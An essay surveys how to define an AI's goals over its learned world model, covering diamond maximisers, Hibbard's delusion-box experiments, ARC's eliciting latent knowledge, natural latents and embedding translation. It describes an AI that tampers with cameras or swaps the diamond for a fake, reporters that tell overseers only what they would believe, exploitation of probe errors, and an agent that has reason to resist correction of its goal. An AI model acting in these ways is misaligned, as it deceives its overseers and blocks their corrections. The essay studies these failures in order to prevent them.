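A commenter on Arbital's page thinks this whole line of argument depends on the choice of diamond. The commenter argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and then define diamond within it. The commenter considers this approach obviously a dead end for any realistic goal, and almost as obviously for diamond. According to the comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently.

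The commenter prefers indirect specifications, which give the machine a way to work out what someone means instead of a finished definition. Suppose a machine has learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, without ever defining it in terms of carbon atoms. When its model of physics changes, it has no such definition to replace. It can use the same method of learning again, or its beliefs about programmers may adjust along with its other beliefs.

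Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI, chose diamond for a different reason. They wanted an easy case, because anything still missing there will not come from faster computers. *MIRI's Approach* argues that nobody could yet build a beneficial AI even by brute force. It describes a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. A computer that large could play perfect chess by searching every line of play and checking the final positions against the rules. It could also search every plan for making diamond, but somebody would still have to tell it how to recognise diamond in the results.

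Arbital argues that if we can't solve the problem for diamond, we probably can't solve it for much more complicated values. I think this is a good reason to study the example, but it does not show that the solution has to begin with diamond. The inference would be wrong if a machine could learn many human concepts by one method, since it might then learn the concepts of coffee and diamond together, without anyone first finding a special definition for either.

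A reader of *MIRI's Approach* proposed testing AI systems for safety long before they become superintelligent and keeping the designs that do best. AIXI-atomic shows a limit of this idea. It would have made diamonds in every test its designers could have devised from what they knew, because it fails only when it discovers something they hadn't. Testing would catch the fault only if the tests included such a discovery.

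The commenter on Arbital's page concedes that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem, but objects that AIXI-atomic is a strange way to describe it or try to solve it. The commenter adds that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that nobody seemed to have explained it publicly.

The objection succeeds against definitions written in terms of atoms, which almost nobody now proposes to use. It does not settle whether a learned concept refers to the thing itself or only to the evidence for it. A machine that learns "diamond" from labelled photographs might learn to recognise diamonds or whatever looks like a diamond in a photograph, since both would fit the labels.

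Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, credit MIRI's researchers with working on ontology identification long before them, but their own goal is narrower. They want correct answers in straightforward cases, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and leave aside strange future worlds. In an example they call unrealistic, a machine's model describes the world in terms of quarks, and a person doesn't know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond but does know that diamond is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The designer searches for a function of the machine's model that fits these clues. They say the main difficulty is to keep the search from finding a function that gives what a person would believe after looking at the evidence, because that function would count a fake as a diamond if it could fool every inspector.

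## Utility computed from the agent's learned model

A designer who can't describe coffee in terms of particles could let the agent build its own model of the world and then define the goal in terms of that model. Hibbard, who proposed such model-based utility functions, took the idea from the way he cared about his dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He judged their happiness from his mental model and used the silence only as evidence. Watching a film would show him fictional events without changing what he believed about the dogs.

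Hibbard's agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's internal states. It uses the single model that best combines accuracy with brevity.

The history seldom settles what state the world is in, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here h is the interaction history, q is the model, and the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's internal states. P(z | h, q) is the probability that the model went through z, given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h, z) is the utility in that case. If utility depends on one hidden true-or-false variable s, only two terms remain:

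u(h) = P(s true | h, q) · u(s true) + P(s false | h, q) · u(s false).

Suppose the kitchen robot's camera shows a mug of brown liquid, and s is true if the liquid is coffee. The designer sets the utility at 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. If the robot remembers filling the mug from the coffee pot, its model might give s a probability of 0.98, and the utility is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. If it remembers lifting the mug out of a sink full of dishwater, the probability and the utility might both be 0.03, even if the camera image looks the same.

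Formally, u is still a function of the interaction history, because the history determines the model and the probabilities. But the designer now writes a function of mugs and coffee, and the agent connects these to camera frames. The history has to include the robot's actions as well as its observations, so that the model can attribute a frame to a photograph the robot held up.

### Two tests with a delusion box

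Hibbard tried the idea in two small environments where the agent can overwrite its own observations, as it could with a delusion box. The first has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step they change as follows:

- r takes the value that s had one step earlier.
- v takes the value that r had one step earlier.
- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true one step earlier, and false otherwise, except that with a probability of 1% it takes the opposite value.

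The agent observes s and v but never r. Its utility is 1 when its guess equals r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

During a training period, the agent learns how the variables behave. It mostly sees a pattern that repeats every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent's model needs a third variable. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the pattern has usually advanced by the right number of steps, so something outside the agent must be keeping count. Hibbard had a short program try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules fitted. The agent will therefore very probably learn the right model, although the random exceptions could by coincidence lead it to a different one.

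In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calculates that the agent will guess r correctly 99% of the time if it leaves its observations alone and 50% of the time if it keeps overwriting them. The first figure should be 100% for an agent with a clear view, because r copies the value of s that the agent saw one step earlier. Overwriting a single observation would lower the chance that its next guess is correct to 99%, so the agent still does better by leaving the box alone.

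In the second environment, utility depends on a variable that the agent can see but must predict one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent with a clear view predicts three of every four values with certainty and guesses the fourth correctly half the time, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting its observations averages 0.5.

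Hibbard acknowledges that these examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deceiving itself. His general explanation is that such agents need accurate estimates to maximise utility, so they need to keep observing. He notes an exception for environments without randomness, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

In both examples the agent earns utility by guessing correctly, so any loss of information lowers its expected utility. A goal such as having coffee gives an agent less reason to preserve information. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the mug on your desk is full. If it looks, it has a 0.7 chance of becoming certain that the mug is full and a 0.3 chance of becoming certain that it is empty, so its expected utility is still 0.7. Looking helps only because the robot can then fill an empty mug. If there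 were no coffee left in the kitchen, the robot would be indifferent between checking the mug and covering its camera. But it would gain nothing by deceiving itself, as long as its model correctly predicted what the deception would do.

An agent might also rewrite its utility function so that the delusion box became attractive. Hibbard proves that his agent would not do this if it changes its program only for a definite gain, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. The agent would judge the rewrite by its present utility function, under which the rewrite brings no gain.

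### Writing the goal before the model exists

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function is about, so Hibbard relies on specifications, which the agent later matches to its model. In the first environment, the specification matched r because r was the only variable the agent could not see. If the agent could see all three variables, the specification would match none of them, and if it could see only one, the specification would match two. Hibbard therefore treats a specification as an assumption about the environment, and thinks that designers of agents for the physical world will usually be able to make valid assumptions.

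A wrong match is worse than no match, because the agent keeps acting without detecting the error. Suppose the designer specifies coffee as "whatever makes the mug look dark and the robot's arm register an extra 300 grams". The robot's model might contain both the drink and a combined signal from its camera and arm, and the two would normally occur together. A robot that matched the specification to the signal would behave well until it found a way to produce the signal without the drink. Even with a perfectly accurate model, it would have a utility function over observations, with all the faults of such functions.

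The match can also be right while the model is wrong. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Similarly, a robot that models cleaning fluid as coffee would assign full utility to a poisonous drink. One remedy is to keep updating the model and the utility function together, but Hibbard points out that the agent's current function may give it a reason to prevent the update. For example, if a robot's function counts tea as coffee and the robot expects a correction, it can foresee that its cups of tea will become worthless.

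### A perfect predictor that nobody can read

Hibbard's assumption that an algorithm can do the matching is a large one, because designers who know exactly what diamonds are still don't know how the agent's model represents them. Arbital calls this difficulty "unknown representation". It is different from the problem with AIXI-atomic, which failed because its designers did not know what diamonds are made of.

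Suppose two programs correctly predict every frame from a webcam pointed at a tray with three diamonds on it. The first program keeps a list of objects and their positions, with three entries for diamonds. The second stores the whole scene as one large number and unpacks it only to produce pixels. A utility function that counts diamond entries in a list would return 3 for the first program and nothing meaningful for the second. A designer who studied the second program could write a decoder for it, but that decoder might fail on another program, and AIXI considers all possible programs.

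In an extreme case that Arbital describes, the best predictor simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and uses that civilisation to predict the webcam's output. To count real diamonds, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and find a concept resembling "diamond". Even then, it would get a count only if the civilisation had already worked out how many diamonds there were. Accurate predictions alone don't rule out such a program, though nobody expects an ordinary webcam to require one, so a rule for reading every possible predictor would have to cover it.

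This argument is about arbitrary programs, so it leaves open whether a designer could read the kinds of model that real agents learn, or build an agent that considers only readable models.

### Restricting the agent to readable models

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses written in a language people can read, which it calls "transparent priors". Its simplest example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables that each have a rule giving their probabilities from the variables that affect them. The rules for s, r and v make up such a network. Hibbard's agent considered only models of this kind, so r appeared in its model as a separate item that a specification could pick out.

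In a causal model, the designer can refer to things by what they cause and how they fit together. Arbital lists several ways to find diamonds in one:

- Search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, starting from pictures that people have labelled.
- Search for a matching structure, such as things that each have bonds to four similar things.
- Have the agent ask its programmers when more than one candidate fits.
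- Have the programmers inspect the model and point to the right category.

None of these methods requires the designer to know in advance that the agent will file diamonds under, say, category 803,844. A program that searches for the right structure can also search again after the model changes. But each method leaves several candidates for what counts as a diamond. A picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the lens and the photographer, and a glass replica among the labelled pictures would widen the category to include glass. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities rather than pursue a mixture of the candidates.

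Even with this remedy, a model written in a readable language can be unreadable. The variables in a dynamic Bayesian network might represent the memory cells of a computer, and the rules might describe its wiring. If this simulated computer ran the program that stores the whole tray as one number, a person could follow every causal link and still not be able to identify a diamond. Using a language too limited to describe a computer doesn't seem like a solution, because the agent will have to model the real world's many computers.

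Arbital expresses the hope that in a rich enough language, with objects and categories of similar objects, the simplest accurate model will already contain a category for diamonds. This is a conjecture about the internal structure of good predictors, which researchers can partly test on trained neural networks.

### Looking for Newton in a network

Most predictive models are now neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic. Developers don't require these networks to represent what they learn in a readable language. To test whether a network represents some quantity, researchers often record its internal numbers, called activations, on many inputs and fit a probe, a simple formula that recovers the quantity from them, usually as a weighted sum. They score the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always giving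 the average.

Planetary motion makes a good test because physicists know what a network should find. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of simulated orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One took the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

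In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simplified version of the problem. They found that a probe of Vafa and colleagues' network could recover even the planets' coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. The earlier team had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could see (Newton's laws need only the last two).

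| | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Accuracy of long predictions | Lower | Higher |

A designer whose goal depended on force could read the force almost perfectly from the network on the left. But the network on the right predicted better, apparently by fitting ellipses as Kepler did. So even in this simple case, the conjecture that good predictors will contain the categories people want fails unless someone restricts the network in the right way. Liu and colleagues knew which restriction to impose because Newton had already solved the problem, and they concede that researchers must know what to look for before they can use a probe.

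The R² of about 0.9 for force in the ellipse-fitting network doesn't show that the network uses force to make predictions, because a probe can recover much of the force from other quantities. A planet's position determines the direction of the force on it and, for a given star and planet, the strength. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can recover several descriptions of the world from the same activations, it can't show which one the network relies on.

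Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained the networks further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks' information about the board was enough to predict legal moves, but it would not be enough for a utility function that counted the pieces of each colour.

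### From a concept to a goal

These were small networks with one narrow task. Language models learn from text about almost everything, and researchers have found far more in them. One method, the sparse autoencoder, uses a second network to represent a model's activations with a few active units from a very large set. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the 34 million units that researchers obtained with this method from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 language model. Many of the units correspond to something a person can recognise, but not all are clearly concepts.

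Even a unit that represented coffee perfectly would not give a designer a utility function. The unit might be active when the robot thinks that you have coffee, when it thinks that you have none, and when it remembers a film about a café. A goal needs the proposition that you have coffee, and, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes, a concept is not a proposition. *Position* (2025), a survey of results with sparse autoencoders, also finds that they have done well at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, and that the negative results come from tasks that involve acting on known concepts. Basing a goal on coffee would mean acting on a known concept.

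Researchers have begun to use probes as rewards, so a quantity located inside a network can already serve as a training signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal features to train a model to make factually correct claims, since checking such claims independently is expensive. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice tasks and uses a probe to estimate how useful each task would be. It is less clear whether a probe's output can safely serve as the whole goal, because a machine that searches for high scores will also find cases that the probe wrongly scores highly.

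Suppose a probe badly overrates 1 plan in 10,000. If the designers test it on 1,000 random plans, they have a 90% chance of seeing no such error. But a machine that compares a million plans will come across about 100 overrated ones. If the best accurately rated plan scores 0.9 and some of the overrated ones score 1, the machine will choose an overrated one.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes precautions against this kind of failure. A separate check rejects invalid tasks regardless of the probe's score, and one version uses several probes and takes the least favourable score. If two probes made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about only 1 plan in 100 million. However, probes that are trained on the same examples and read the same network are likely to share many of their mistakes.

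The researchers also attach the probe to a frozen copy of the network, which training does not change. The model in training can then raise its reward only by writing tasks that score better, not by shifting its own activations. The drawback for a utility function is that a frozen network learns nothing new. If the kitchen robot's goal depends on such a copy, the robot can keep learning about coffee, but its goal will still use the concept of coffee that the copy had when the designers froze it.

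## Carrying a goal from one model of the world to another

Unless designers freeze the part of the model that a goal depends on, something has to translate the goal whenever the model changes. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and says that no general formula for it is known, even for a goal as simple as making diamond. According to Arbital, the need for a formula will probably arise long before any discovery in physics, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds first.

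### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc offers a formula for small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model enters a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. That state produces an observation. A designer has written a utility function for an old model of this kind, which the agent has since replaced with a new one.

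The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state o. The old utility function then carries over:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o),

where the sum runs over the old states. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and otherwise to one worth 0, it is worth 0.7.

Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble each other, and he wants φ to be as close as possible to an exact match between them. It should depend on how the states behave and not on their names. He also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other:

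- To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the starting state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. The same works in the other direction.
- A state and its translation lead to the same observations.

Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be the table of probabilities for observations, with the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

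Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The products run from right to left, so ψT₀ˣφ means "translate to the old model, act, translate back". The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term. This map contradicts the paper's explanation and would mean multiplying tables of incompatible sizes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For true probabilities p and approximate ones q, it equals Σ p log(p/q), added up over the starting states. It is 0 when q matches p, and infinite when q is 0 for something that can happen.

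### The corridor with five places

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go beyond an end, it stays put. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The best φ from ten runs was:

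| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows what one new place corresponds to. Only the new right end corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the other four places get 0. The agent should still stand at the right end, which is what most people would say it should do.

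The observations determine where φ sends the two ends. If φ sent the new right end to old place 3, the old model would predict seeing neither end, and the divergence would be infinite. The transitions match new place 4 to old place 3, because each is one step left of the right end. The new middle place has no counterpart, and φ divides it almost equally between old places 2 and 3.

A goal about the middle of the corridor would be harder to carry over. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 3, the new places would have utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and it would go to new place 4. That is reasonable if the designer meant "next to the right end", but wrong if the designer meant "third from the left". The old utility function is the same under both readings, so we can't tell from it which one the designer meant.

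De Blanc observes that translating a place into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the ends, and fairly well for old places 2 and 3, which return as themselves with a probability of about 0.85. The new middle place returns as itself with a probability of only 0.28, less often than it returns as either neighbour. Predictions from there that go through the old model are also poor. One step to the right always leads to new place 4, but the predicted probability is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the right end, two places away. This error does no harm here, because the agent plans with the new model and uses φ only to score the results.

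De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the subject. It covers only finite models and is too slow for large ones. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 numbers, but a kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so a single map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. Arbital gives the example of a person who learns that everything consists of atoms and feels that love or beauty can no longer be real. According to Arbital, people's desires attach to their ordinary representations of other people, not to pictures of atoms, so this person has failed to find the old objects of value in the new model.

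Another problem is that a goal can depend on a difference that doesn't help predict observations, and the criterion may not preserve such a difference. Suppose both models contain the states "diamond in a sealed box" and "glass in a sealed box", which look alike and respond alike to every action. A map that swaps them scores perfectly, so the program might return it, and the agent would then guard the glass instead of the diamond. If the agent could open the box and try to scratch the stone, the swapped map would make false predictions and score worse than the correct one.

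### Values that refer to a human's model

De Blanc's designer knows what the old model contains, but when the goal comes from someone's values, the old model is in that person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and each other's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the things themselves, so someone who wants strangers to be happy would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are.

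Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that few people hear about. The AI doesn't yet know that the genocide matters, so it doesn't pick out pictures of it, and the person ranks this world about as high as a similar world without it. In a few other worlds, a news broadcast shows mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

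The person's ranking depends on their estimate of each world, and the AI has learned to improve the estimate. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But the person would have to predict what each action leads to, and an action may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The AI could also watch how people behave, but a person's choices can't reveal how much they value a stranger's happiness if none of those choices can affect the stranger.

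An AI that relies on the human's model of the world will therefore make the human's mistakes, but the AI's own model may have no variable for what the human values. In the extreme case, the valued thing doesn't exist, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

De Blanc's method gives an answer even when the new model doesn't contain the thing the agent valued. Suppose the old model has two states, "happy ghosts" and "unhappy ghosts", which look the same and never change into each other, and the new model has a single state and no ghosts. Each column of φ has to add up to 1, so the new state must correspond to something, and the best-scoring map treats it as half of each old state. If happy ghosts had a utility of 1 and unhappy ghosts 0, the new state gets a constant 0.5, which can't affect any choice, so the agent stops doing things for ghosts. That seems sensible,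 but the same 0.5 could also mean that the ghosts exist and nobody knows their mood, so a person can't tell from the number that one of their values was about something that doesn't exist.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies this problem for trained networks and calls it "eliciting latent knowledge". *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

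In Christiano and colleagues' main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The AI looks for actions whose predicted footage people will approve. It might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

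Suppose that the predictor and the people each model the world as a network of variables linked by probabilities. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator computes each human concept from the predictor's variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which description applies.
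- The human simulator ignores everything except the actions and the footage. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

If the people labelled every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training. If they made mistakes, the simulator scores higher in training. Suppose something fooled the people in 20 of 10,000 cases. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator answers those 20 cases correctly and is marked wrong. An AI whose goal was defined by the simulator's answers would again have a utility function over observations, with a person's beliefs added as an extra step.

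Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator, and for each one they construct a case in which it fails:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human thinking, the translator only a definition for each concept | With a large enough predictor, the definitions become longer than the model of a person |
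| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reasoning as a person would may be cheap in the training cases |
| Dependence on the predictor's last steps | The predictor locates the diamond before it works out the footage | A robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice, so people's beliefs are predictable before the theft is |
| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in an almost identical case where people can't see it | The reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent |

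They consider the second and fourth penalties still open. A set of training cases might exist in which the translator is much faster, and they describe their argument against the consistency check as far from conclusive. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage.

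ARC rejects a method if anyone there can describe even one possible predictor that defeats it, so these failures don't show that real networks usually learn to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy cases will sometimes be enough. They doubt that the difficulty will come from new physics, and worry more about networks that do part of their computation in ways that match no human idea, at either a higher or a lower level of detail.

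### Concepts that two learners must share

ARC's work assumes that there is a way to map between the predictor's model and the human's, because, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, both reflect some underlying reality. Wentworth similarly hopes that many concepts can be mapped between models, though not the concept of ghosts. For example, an alien with a very different model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about others.

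Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a map must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ. The theorem assumes:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: within each model, the latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

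Alice can then be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ is, if and only if her variable meets one more condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. In one direction of the proof, X₁ and X₂ both carry the value of Λᴬ, by redundancy. Everything they share goes through Λᴮ, by mediation, so Λᴮ must carry that value too. In the other direction, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

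Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature very precisely, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. This applies to de Blanc's example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. If the new model still explains what the two portions of gas have in common, it must contain the temperature in some form.

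The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias equally likely. Given the second batch, her average uncertainty about the majority in the first is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. According to the theorem, the coin's bias must then determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

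Many concepts don't meet the conditions. If you take two spoonfuls from a mug, each shows whether the drink is coffee, so "coffee" comes close to being a natural latent. But neither shows whose coffee it is, so ownership doesn't meet the conditions. Even when a concept does meet them, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard.

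It gives little help with the vault for a related reason. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras. Redundancy then means that each camera alone shows whether the diamond is there. Nobody could steal it unseen, so the direct translator and the human simulator would always agree. To cover a hidden theft, X₁ and X₂ would have to be things the cameras don't show, such as two halves of the diamond. Alice and Bob would have to make the same predictions about those things, which people may be unable to check.

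### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Experiments can test how far trained networks share concepts. Many language systems turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two systems can give the same sentence completely different numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network called vec2vec to translate between the embeddings of such systems without any examples of the same text in both.

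vec2vec was trained on a million embeddings from each system, all of different texts. It learned to convert both kinds into a common form and back, under several constraints. Translated embeddings had to be indistinguishable from genuine ones to a second network trained to detect them. An embedding translated to the other system and back had to return almost unchanged, and embeddings that were close together before translation had to stay close together.

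To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the closest genuine embedding belonged to the same text. The first three rows of this table cover pairs of systems built on different base networks:

| Texts | Number of candidates | Correct first choices, from worst to best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
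| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, with CLIP, a system trained partly on images, on one side | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Guessing would be right about once in 8,192 tries, so the first row is strong evidence that the systems share a structure that training can find. The medical records show how badly the translation can fail on unfamiliar material, even when average similarity is high. For one pair of systems, the average similarity between the translated and correct embeddings was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, but the first choice was correct for only 1% of the records. A goal that depended on picking out one patient would fail with that translation.

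Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. In a separate test, they gave vec2vec fewer embeddings from one of the two systems. Its first choice was correct for 81% of the texts with 50,000 embeddings, but for only 1% with 10,000. Other researchers have matched speech to text without paired examples. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this works surprisingly well, but not as well as training with pairs.

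Jha and colleagues see their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, even when the representations have not become more alike. After each score was compared with the scores that chance would produce, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

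The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they capture local or overall structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction can remove the growth in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, and concludes that overall convergence is still an open question.

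If two networks agree only on which concepts are closest to each other, a goal might carry over in part. For example, both models could have tea among the things closest to coffee but disagree about how close it is. A translator could find coffee in the new model, but if the utility function gave tea partial credit based on its distance from coffee, that credit would change.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

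A map from the old model to the new one can be right about every clear case and still leave others undecided. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same kind of chemical bonds. In an example from Arbital, a diamond maximiser has just learned about neutrons, and the question is whether it should count carbon-14 as carbon. Defining carbon as "a nucleus with six protons" includes carbon-14, but adding "and six neutrons" excludes it. If the old model could not distinguish the two kinds of atom, both definitions are faithful to it.

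More physics doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Half of any amount of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which would matter to someone who wants diamonds to last for ever but not to someone who wants a drill bit this year. The instruction to maximise diamond doesn't specify either purpose.

Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People ordinarily apply the word to whole human beings. Once they know that minds have parts, they can describe a chimpanzee as having empathy and the ability to plan, but a smaller frontal cortex than a human's and no recursive language. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, a definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will either include or exclude chimpanzees, and whoever writes it decides how much a machine will value them.

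Suppose a machine can rescue either one human or five chimpanzees from a fire, and its goal is to save as many persons as possible. It saves the chimpanzees if each counts as more than a fifth of a person, and the human if each counts as less. Measuring a chimpanzee's brain can't determine that fraction unless someone has already decided which features of a brain matter and how much.

Redrawing a category can therefore be a choice of values. The old category covered only the cases that the old model could describe. Several new categories can match it on all of those cases but differ on a new one. Choosing among them changes no prediction about the world, so evidence can't settle the choice. The dispute over whether people with amyloid but a normal memory have Alzheimer's disease is an example.

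There may be a correct answer about chimpanzees that people would reach if they thought about it for long enough. De Blanc's criterion would not find that answer, because it compares only transitions and observations. The machine would need information about what people value and why, in addition to an accurate map.

Arbital suggests using a formal method to carry the goal over to at least the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon, and having the machine identify borderline cases and ask its programmers about them. But the machine also needs a definition of "programmer", which can fail in the same way. If it defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, a machine that finds only quantum fields won't be able to identify them. The problem is easier if most changes to the model leave its everyday level of people and objects intact, because the machine can then still identify its programmers at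 that level while it revises its physics.

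## Utility over propositions instead of complete worlds

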